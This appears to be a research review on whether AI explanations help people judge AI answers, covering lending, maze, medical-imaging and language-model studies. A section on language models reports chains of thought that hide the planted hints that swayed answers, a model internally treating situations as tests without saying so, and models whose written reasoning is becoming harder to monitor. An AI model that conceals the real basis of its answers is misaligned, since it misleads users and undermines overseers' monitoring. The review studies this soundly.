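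The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but tracing them through the maze was tedious. People who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation persuaded people, they should have accepted more wrong answers. However, the researchers had deliberately removed things that build trust, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", which may have hidden this effect.

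The 0% in study 3 calls for caution because only 15 people saw the blue routes, and each of them saw just three wrong answers. More importantly, software that can turn a route blue when it crosses a wall has already detected the error and doesn't need a person to find it. The ordinary highlighted route is a fairer test, but even it always contained a visible mistake when the answer was wrong, which is true of few real explanations.

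### Answers that a person can verify

Fok and Weld propose a general rule that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, which fits these results. Verifying an answer can be much easier than finding one. Finding the way through a large maze may mean trying every passage, but checking a given route only requires following it. Many problems in computer science are similar. For example, it can be very slow to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

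With a list of feature weights, however, the loan officer can confirm that the refused applicant's attributions add up to the score, but not that the score is right.

The same style of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can see that the answer is correct. Now suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find that out.

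On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A route out of the maze is just as good if the AI found the exit some other way and drew the route afterwards. A perfectly faithful list of a large model's weights doesn't help anyone check its answer. More faithful attributions would help developers find faults, but they wouldn't solve the loan officer's problem.

Fok and Weld support their rule with a table of 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, including Bansal's two, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence was enough to produce that result without an explanation.

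The match may partly reflect hindsight, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, already knowing how the experiments had turned out. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which makes it easier to classify an explanation to fit the result. New predictions would be a better test, and they make one about a different maze task, in which the person must say which of three exits has the shortest route. They expect that showing a route to one exit won't help, because there is nothing to compare it with, but that showing the shortest routes to all three will.

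Checking an explanation can also show that it is wrong without showing whether the AI's answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit may be reachable another way, so the person still has to solve the maze.

A harder problem is that nobody can verify many of AI's predictions at the time people use them. Whether a borrower will repay depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job, and the same is true of whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation can't let a loan officer check the prediction the way a route lets someone check the solution to a maze. It might still expose a gross error, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer. But the reasons given for a wrong prediction are often sensible, so the officer can't tell from them that the prediction is wrong.

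### What people already know

When people can't verify an answer, they have to rely on their own knowledge. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding whether to accept an AI's predictions. Half of them used facts such as age and occupation to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's help. In the second round, half of the cases came with LIME attributions and half with two similar past cases, each showing the AI's prediction and the right answer.

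Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who knew that lorry drivers could earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Some disagreed with the importance the explanation gave a particular fact. Others saw signs that the prediction was unreliable, especially in the past cases. If the AI had been wrong about both similar people, participants rightly became suspicious, because this never happened on a case the AI got right.

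The attributions tended to interfere with people's own judgment. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less", and another skimmed the colours instead of reading the biography. People who felt unsure often deferred to the AI, even on cases they had judged correctly when working alone.

The counts of decisions that Chen and colleagues report make it possible to work out the two rates in the accuracy formula, p·g + (1 − p)·r:

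| Task and explanation | Correct AI answers accepted (g) | Wrong AI answers corrected (r) | Accuracy in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, attributions | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income, past cases | 91% | 38% | 71% |
| Biographies, attributions | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Biographies, past cases | 85% | 49% | 71% |

People working alone were right about 60% of the time on both tasks, and the AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. When people were shown past cases, they did better than either they or the AI did alone, which is called complementary performance. When shown attributions, they corrected only about a fifth of the AI's errors and did little or no better than when working alone.

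That success depended on how the researchers chose the cases. They wanted plenty of errors to study, so they chose cases so that the AI was wrong on 6 out of 16. In ordinary testing, the same models were right 80.8% of the time on incomes and 75.4% on biographies. If people accepted and corrected answers at the same rates when the AI was that accurate, those shown past cases would be right about 81% of the time on incomes and 76% on biographies, barely better than the AI alone. Those shown attributions would be right about 73% of the time on both. Past cases would still work better than attributions, but a lender that used them would gain almost no accuracy from having a person in the process.

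The study was also small, and nobody in it saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so it can't show how much the past cases helped beyond the predictions alone. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than attributions. The kind of example may matter, since a past case is evidence about the AI's reliability if the AI got it wrong, but not if it merely illustrates a typical high earner.

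### Whether professionals would do better

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. A lender's staff know more about lending and have more to lose from a bad loan. In the fourth maze study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so people with serious stakes might check more carefully. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to high-stakes decisions. Real work can also bring time pressure, which would make checking harder.

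Experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. About 40% of the people in the hiring experiment had worked as recruiters, and Hunsicker and colleagues found no sign that this experience affected the main results. Explanations also failed to produce complementary performance in choosing treatment for sepsis, one of the tasks in Fok and Weld's table.

Data scientists have trouble too, although XAI should suit them best. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists examined a model that predicted incomes from US census records. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a tool that draws a separate curve for each input of a readable model.

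Four of the 11 found the problem with age. Three noticed that education appeared twice under different names, and three questioned how arbitrarily the researchers had grouped working hours. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but they could have seen that without an explanation.

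Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and people leaned towards putting the model into use even when they had noticed something suspicious. They did this even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced people were less likely to do so. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Everyone in the first study had a tool, so that study can't show whether people would have found fewer faults without one. But it does weaken the argument that XAI works well as long as experts use it.

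### Making people think first

If people accept wrong answers because checking takes effort, a designer can either make checking easier or make it harder to skip. The second approach is called cognitive forcing. A designer might make people wait before they see an explanation, or ask them to write down their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021 with questions about the nutritional content of food in photographs. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than they did with ordinary explanations, but also fewer of its right ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

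Whether that trade-off is worthwhile again depends on the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time, people who reject one more in every hundred of its right answers must correct four more in every hundred of its wrong ones to get as many answers right overall as before.

Similarly, participants in the third apartment experiment gave an estimate before they saw the model, and they became better at correcting its mistakes. But asking for a first answer isn't always enough. Participants in the car experiment also gave one, but they abandoned more right answers than wrong ones when they saw the AI's advice.

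Tim Miller, who had earlier reviewed psychology research on what people want from explanations, proposed a bigger change in 2023. The AI would present evidence for and against each of several hypotheses without recommending one, and the person would weigh the evidence and decide. For example, a loan officer would see which facts suggest that the applicant will repay and which suggest default, but no overall score.

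Removing the recommendation might help, because in the hiring experiment people's ratings shifted towards the AI's number even when they could tell it was wrong. Like Miller's proposal, the past cases in Chen's study gave people evidence that could count against the AI's answer, whereas an attribution only describes how the AI reached it. But Chen's participants also saw the AI's prediction, so the study didn't test the proposal.

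Fok and Weld say that this kind of hypothesis-driven support may stop people from fixing on one option too early, but they cite no experiment that shows it. They consider it a form of cognitive forcing, which takes time and effort, and they think evidence that people can verify would reduce both. For a loan, much of the evidence would still concern whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can verify in advance. The loan officer would also lose the model's score, which could matter a great deal if the model predicts repayment better than the officer does.

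## Explanations written by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. A loan applicant who can't read a SHAP chart can ask a model why the lender refused the loan, and then why the lender approved a colleague's. This is much closer to how people explain things to each other than a list of attributions is. But fluent sentences can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

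### Self-explanation and chain of thought

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it. Suppose a loan officer asks a model to assess an application, gets the answer "refuse", and asks why. The model composes its reply, called a self-explanation, after the answer, and nothing ensures that it matches the computation that led to "refuse". In that respect, a self-explanation is weaker than LIME, which at least reruns the model on altered applications.

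A chain of thought is a series of steps that a language model writes before it answers. These steps can affect the answer because later text depends on earlier text. For example, if the model first works out that an applicant owes half a year's income, it can use that figure in its decision. Developers adopted chains of thought because they made models more accurate, and now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. But the model also does a great deal of computation between one word and the next, and the text does not necessarily include all of it.

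Users may not see the chain of thought itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily see why a language model chose an answer, but they can plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. The test has four steps:

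1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a suggestion from the user or metadata that gives an answer away.
3. Keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In the remaining cases, the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer, because they introduced it themselves. A chain of thought that doesn't mention it is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

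The best-known results come from a 2025 Anthropic study. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length does not indicate that an explanation is faithful. When further training led a model to exploit the hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

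Young ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those runs and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. How a model was trained affected how often it acknowledged hints more than its size did.

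The rate also depended on the type of hint, and across all the models it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. People often give such hints unintentionally. A loan officer who types "This one looks risky to me, what do you think?" may get a recommendation to refuse the loan, supported by three good reasons but with no mention of the officer's suggestion.

Models that mention the hint in their chain of thought often leave it out of their final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. A user who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

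These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In a separate analysis, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also covers only one influence on the answer, so a model may mention the hint but leave out something else, or omit the hint but describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that an imperfect chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring if it tends to show signs of trouble.

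That defence helps a developer who scans thousands of chains of thought for suspicious passages, but not the refused applicant, who has only one explanation. If the model's real reason was the officer's remark, the applicant could spend months disputing the wrong reason.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

An explanation that misdescribes the model might still help someone judge its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether explanations do this. The participants were university students, who earned money for each correct answer.

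In the first study, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. They chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
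|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. In the cases Cohen and colleagues analysed where the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. With only 27 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The figures also combine text explanations with heatmaps, so they don't show that fluent writing in particular raised people's confidence.

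The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students, each of whom attempted ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from one another. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing the AI's answer, regardless of what else was shown with it.

The groups differed more in error recovery. Students who read written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), while those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%). Each group had 20 students, with four wrong answers per student. A test of all four supported groups together gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two groups also used different models, Claude for the written explanations and DCNet for the probabilities,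 and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group. The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice.

The third experiment gave a very different result. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six. Those who read explanations by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, significantly more than any other group and more than the AI's own 60%.

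Because the AI was right 60% of the time, the accuracy formula becomes 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery, where agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted. For the ChatGPT-5 group that gives (0.6 × 89.2) + (0.4 × 47.5) = 72.5. The same sum gives the other figures in the last column:

| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
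| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the law questions, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were 24 points more accurate than people who saw only its answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Since both rates rose, the explanations would have helped regardless of the AI's accuracy. On the puzzles, people accepted more right answers with written explanations than with probabilities, but corrected fewer wrong ones. If those differences are real, the explanations would do better than probabilities only with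 an AI that is right more than about 72% of the time.

The results on the law questions also call for caution. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake, so the evidence on recovery is less reliable than the evidence on accuracy. No group answered the questions without the AI, although students who scored below 50% with its answer would probably not have reached 72.5% without it. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

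The current version of the paper claims less than an earlier one, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal argument better than a grid of shapes, because the reader has to translate each sentence about the grid back into the picture. They acknowledge that the model, the explanations and the probabilities also differed between the tasks. ChatGPT-5, for example, often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which would make its probabilities a poor warning of mistakes.

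The instructions to the models also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the law questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two on each of the four options. Readers can compare comments on every option, which may make a weak case for the chosen one easier to notice. The experiments can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the task.

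### Convincing explanations of answers that people can't check

Palod and colleagues chose problems that readers would struggle to solve. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants had to say whether each answer was right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

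| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The study concludes that both persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but its figures support this only for one-sided explanations.

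The same problem affects the study's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. The rate was 43.9% with the one-sided case, 41.9% with the chain of thought and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, which is encouraging for Miller's proposal that an AI should present evidence on several hypotheses instead of a recommendation. However, the participants who saw these arguments also saw the AI's answer. Each group also made only about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so the improvement over no explanation was about seven judgments.

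The ratings show more clearly how a plausible explanation can mislead. In 83% of ratings, people said the one-sided case had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote the one-sided case after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so it couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. People who found a chain of thought helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. Among those who found it unhelpful, 66.7% of judgments were correct, mostly because they rejected more answers.

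Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, in which 320 people predicted either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three-quarters also read an explanation that the researchers had prompted the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

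Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the text became more persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Persuasive wording didn't increase this further, and people seemed to follow the extreme version less, perhaps because they noticed the exaggeration. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate.

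The finding that accuracy stayed level offers lenders little reassurance, because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. That feedback gave them a chance to notice that a persuasive AI was sometimes wrong. A loan officer has to wait months or years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

### Chatbots that describe XAI charts

A language model can also put an explanation produced by another method into words. A lender could keep its scoring model, calculate the SHAP values as before, and have a chatbot turn them into a paragraph for the applicant. The paragraph would be accurate only if the SHAP values describe the scoring model correctly and the chatbot describes the SHAP values correctly.

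In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven XAI charts, including SHAP plots, a LIME explanation and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each person saw every chart with and without a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the description, they rated their understanding of how the model worked at 3.96 on a five-point scale, up from 3.61 without it, and their trust in the prediction at 4.01, up from 3.76. People who rarely used XAI tools gained the most.

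Truss and colleagues didn't test whether participants actually understood the charts better. They acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. They also didn't compare good models with bad ones, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was appropriate.

The descriptions also included information that wasn't in the charts. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. It ended its text about the circuit board by saying that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but it can impress readers who don't understand the heatmap.

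Some evidence suggests that real understanding can improve. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study by Martens and colleagues, in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from stories based on SHAP values than from the values themselves. The stories didn't change how often people agreed with the model. A good description could, for instance, help the refused applicant avoid misreading the −0.12 for missed payments, but it wouldn't show whether the score was right.

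### Whether readers can check the reasoning

The law questions seem to fit Fok and Weld's rule about verification, because the reader can compare the explanation with the whole argument on the page. The income and exam predictions also fit, since no paragraph about a student's study habits can establish whether the student will pass.

Verifiability has a harder time explaining the results for the expert explanations. They covered the same kind of question in similarly plain words, yet people who read them got only 55.5% right, 17 points less than with ChatGPT-5's. If verifiability accounts for the difference, it must depend on the particular text as well as the task. The expert text came from a commercial study guide, which Bansal's team had cut to at most two sentences for the right answers, so it may have left readers with more to work out, though this is a guess made after seeing the result.

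The results on engineering problems don't fully fit the pattern either. Participants who said they had no idea how to solve a problem correctly judged 58.9% of the answers when they saw a chain of thought, and 46.7% when they saw only the answer. Perhaps they could spot a bad step even though they couldn't solve the problem themselves, but the samples are small enough that the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

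In a more direct test, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They had inserted one mistake into the reasoning of some solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked people to find the faulty step.

| Format | People who liked it best | Planted errors located | False alarms |
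|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Several attempts, with the majority answer | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors, so here too people preferred something that didn't help them. Plain steps were best for finding errors, and people also rated them easiest to understand. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, so each percentage is based on about two dozen judgments. The difference in false alarms between plain steps and smaller problems is only about three people. The difference in errors located between plain steps and a plan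 is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

These results suggest that the form of an explanation affects how easily people can check it. But every planted error was visible in the text, and the researchers had asked participants to look for errors. A chain of thought that leaves out the real influence on an answer, as in the hint tests, may contain no faulty step, and reading it more carefully won't reveal what is missing.

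### Turning a model's internal activity into text

Another approach is to translate what happens inside the model into words, instead of relying on what the model writes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer of its network to the next. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

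Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a misleading sentence could score well if the second copy had learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in all three Claude models they tested, the descriptions still became more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test, although this did not appear in its written output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because a description of an activation can be plausible but unfaithful, just as a model's explanation of itself can.

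Simpler tools identify single concepts instead of writing sentences. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) reported an improved version of one such tool, a "lens", that more reliably detects the intermediate ideas a model uses to reach an answer. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Developers need such tools more as written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on December 3, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A hint test can't help much if a model barely needs to write anything down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

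Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. These tools require access to a model's activations, so for now they serve the company's staff rather than its chatbot users. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

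## Whether testing can replace explanation in medicine

Doctors who use AI usually have to decide whether to believe its diagnosis without being able to look inside the model. Rozario and Čevora argue that they don't need to look inside, because thorough testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. Medicine is a demanding test of that proposal, since the users are trained professionals and a mistake can kill someone. AI is also common there. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, around three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

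### Explaining one patient's diagnosis

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam set out the medical case against XAI in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply to XAI's critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). In their summary, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that XAI can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but deny that it can support a decision about an individual patient, because doctors often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and so fall back on intuition.

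The difficulty is clearest with images. Suppose a heatmap marks the lower left part of a mole, and a dermatologist finds a sign of melanoma there. The dermatologist would naturally assume that the AI found the same sign, though it may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in that area, which happened to appear more often beside melanomas in the training images. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interpretability gap" for this problem, in which the doctor knows which area mattered but not why. Doctors who fill the gap from their own expertise will tend to find what they expected. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues, writing in Science in 2021, called the false impression that one understands a model better "ersatz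 understanding".

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would leave this gap. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing, both on data like the model's training data and on data from elsewhere. They still see a use for explanations, and in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued for using them to audit and monitor AI systems, which is a job for developers and inspectors more than for bedside doctors.

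### What clinicians did with explanations

If doctors can judge single cases from explanations, they should notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heatmaps.

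The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so the mistake should have been easy to catch. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The heatmaps' apparent benefit could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants less accurate than without AI.

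Chanda and colleagues designed their melanoma system to close the interpretability gap. It names features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines each one on the image. In their experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. The AI's diagnosis raised their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the scores on melanomas and on moles) from 66.2% to 72.3%, but the explanation added less than one percentage point.

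The participants' attitudes changed much more than their accuracy. With explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. On cases the AI got wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this increase could be due to chance. The system indicated when its decisions were uncertain, but participants trusted it just as much in those cases.

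A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit. It used a more accurate model and showed only the highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier system had shown all of its explanations. Accuracy improved by 2.8 percentage points on average with explanations, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse. The dermatologists saw each image first with the plain prediction and later with the explanation, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

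Other experiments have compared the same two kinds of support. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, separate groups of radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with and without explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with heatmaps added in the last round.

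| Experiment | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Melanoma, 116 clinicians | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |

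Results were better with explanations in every row of the table, but only the differences for the 76 dermatologists and the chest X-rays are hard to attribute to chance. In the chest X-ray experiment, both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged as diseased fell from about 32% to 23%, which would spare many people an unnecessary follow-up.

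HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in an August 2026 Nature Medicine study did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. This is probably the dermatology study in which persuasive explanations misled laypeople.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) suggests one reason for the mixed results. An explanation can be correct when the AI's conclusion is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but the AI misidentifies the cause. In the study, correct explanations misled users into agreeing with wrong advice, and inaccurate explanations of right advice also hurt users' performance. Explanations helped when they were accurate for right advice and inaccurate for wrong advice.

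The form of the explanation matters too. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, most of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six. One group saw boxes around the important areas, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference too small to separate the groups. Physicians also followed the advice more quickly with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Over all eight X-rays, these rates imply about 75% accuracy with boxes, the same as always following the AI. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

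### Doctors who ignore good advice

Relying too little on AI is also a danger. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 doctors and medical trainees examine 50 head scans for bleeding inside the skull. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both its prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than following incorrect advice. Annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

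The Lancet Digital Health has since published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise a doctor's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. However, that figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the advice itself. Participants became more confident, but they didn't read the scans significantly faster.

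The AI's accuracy helps explain why rejecting its advice caused so many mistakes. If it is right on 40 scans out of 50, a doctor who rejects 15% of its right answers makes six mistakes, while one who accepts half of its wrong answers makes five. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, also found that ignoring good advice was the more common failure. The AI's advice raised the participants' accuracy by only two points.

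### The comparison with medicines

Rozario and Čevora support their proposal by comparing it to drug approval. A new drug goes through staged trials, in which researchers give it to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest, and monitoring continues after approval. Patients with no medical knowledge trust the result, even though nobody knows how some accepted drugs work. They argue that doctors who can prescribe a drug on that basis should also be able to use a well-tested model that nobody can explain.

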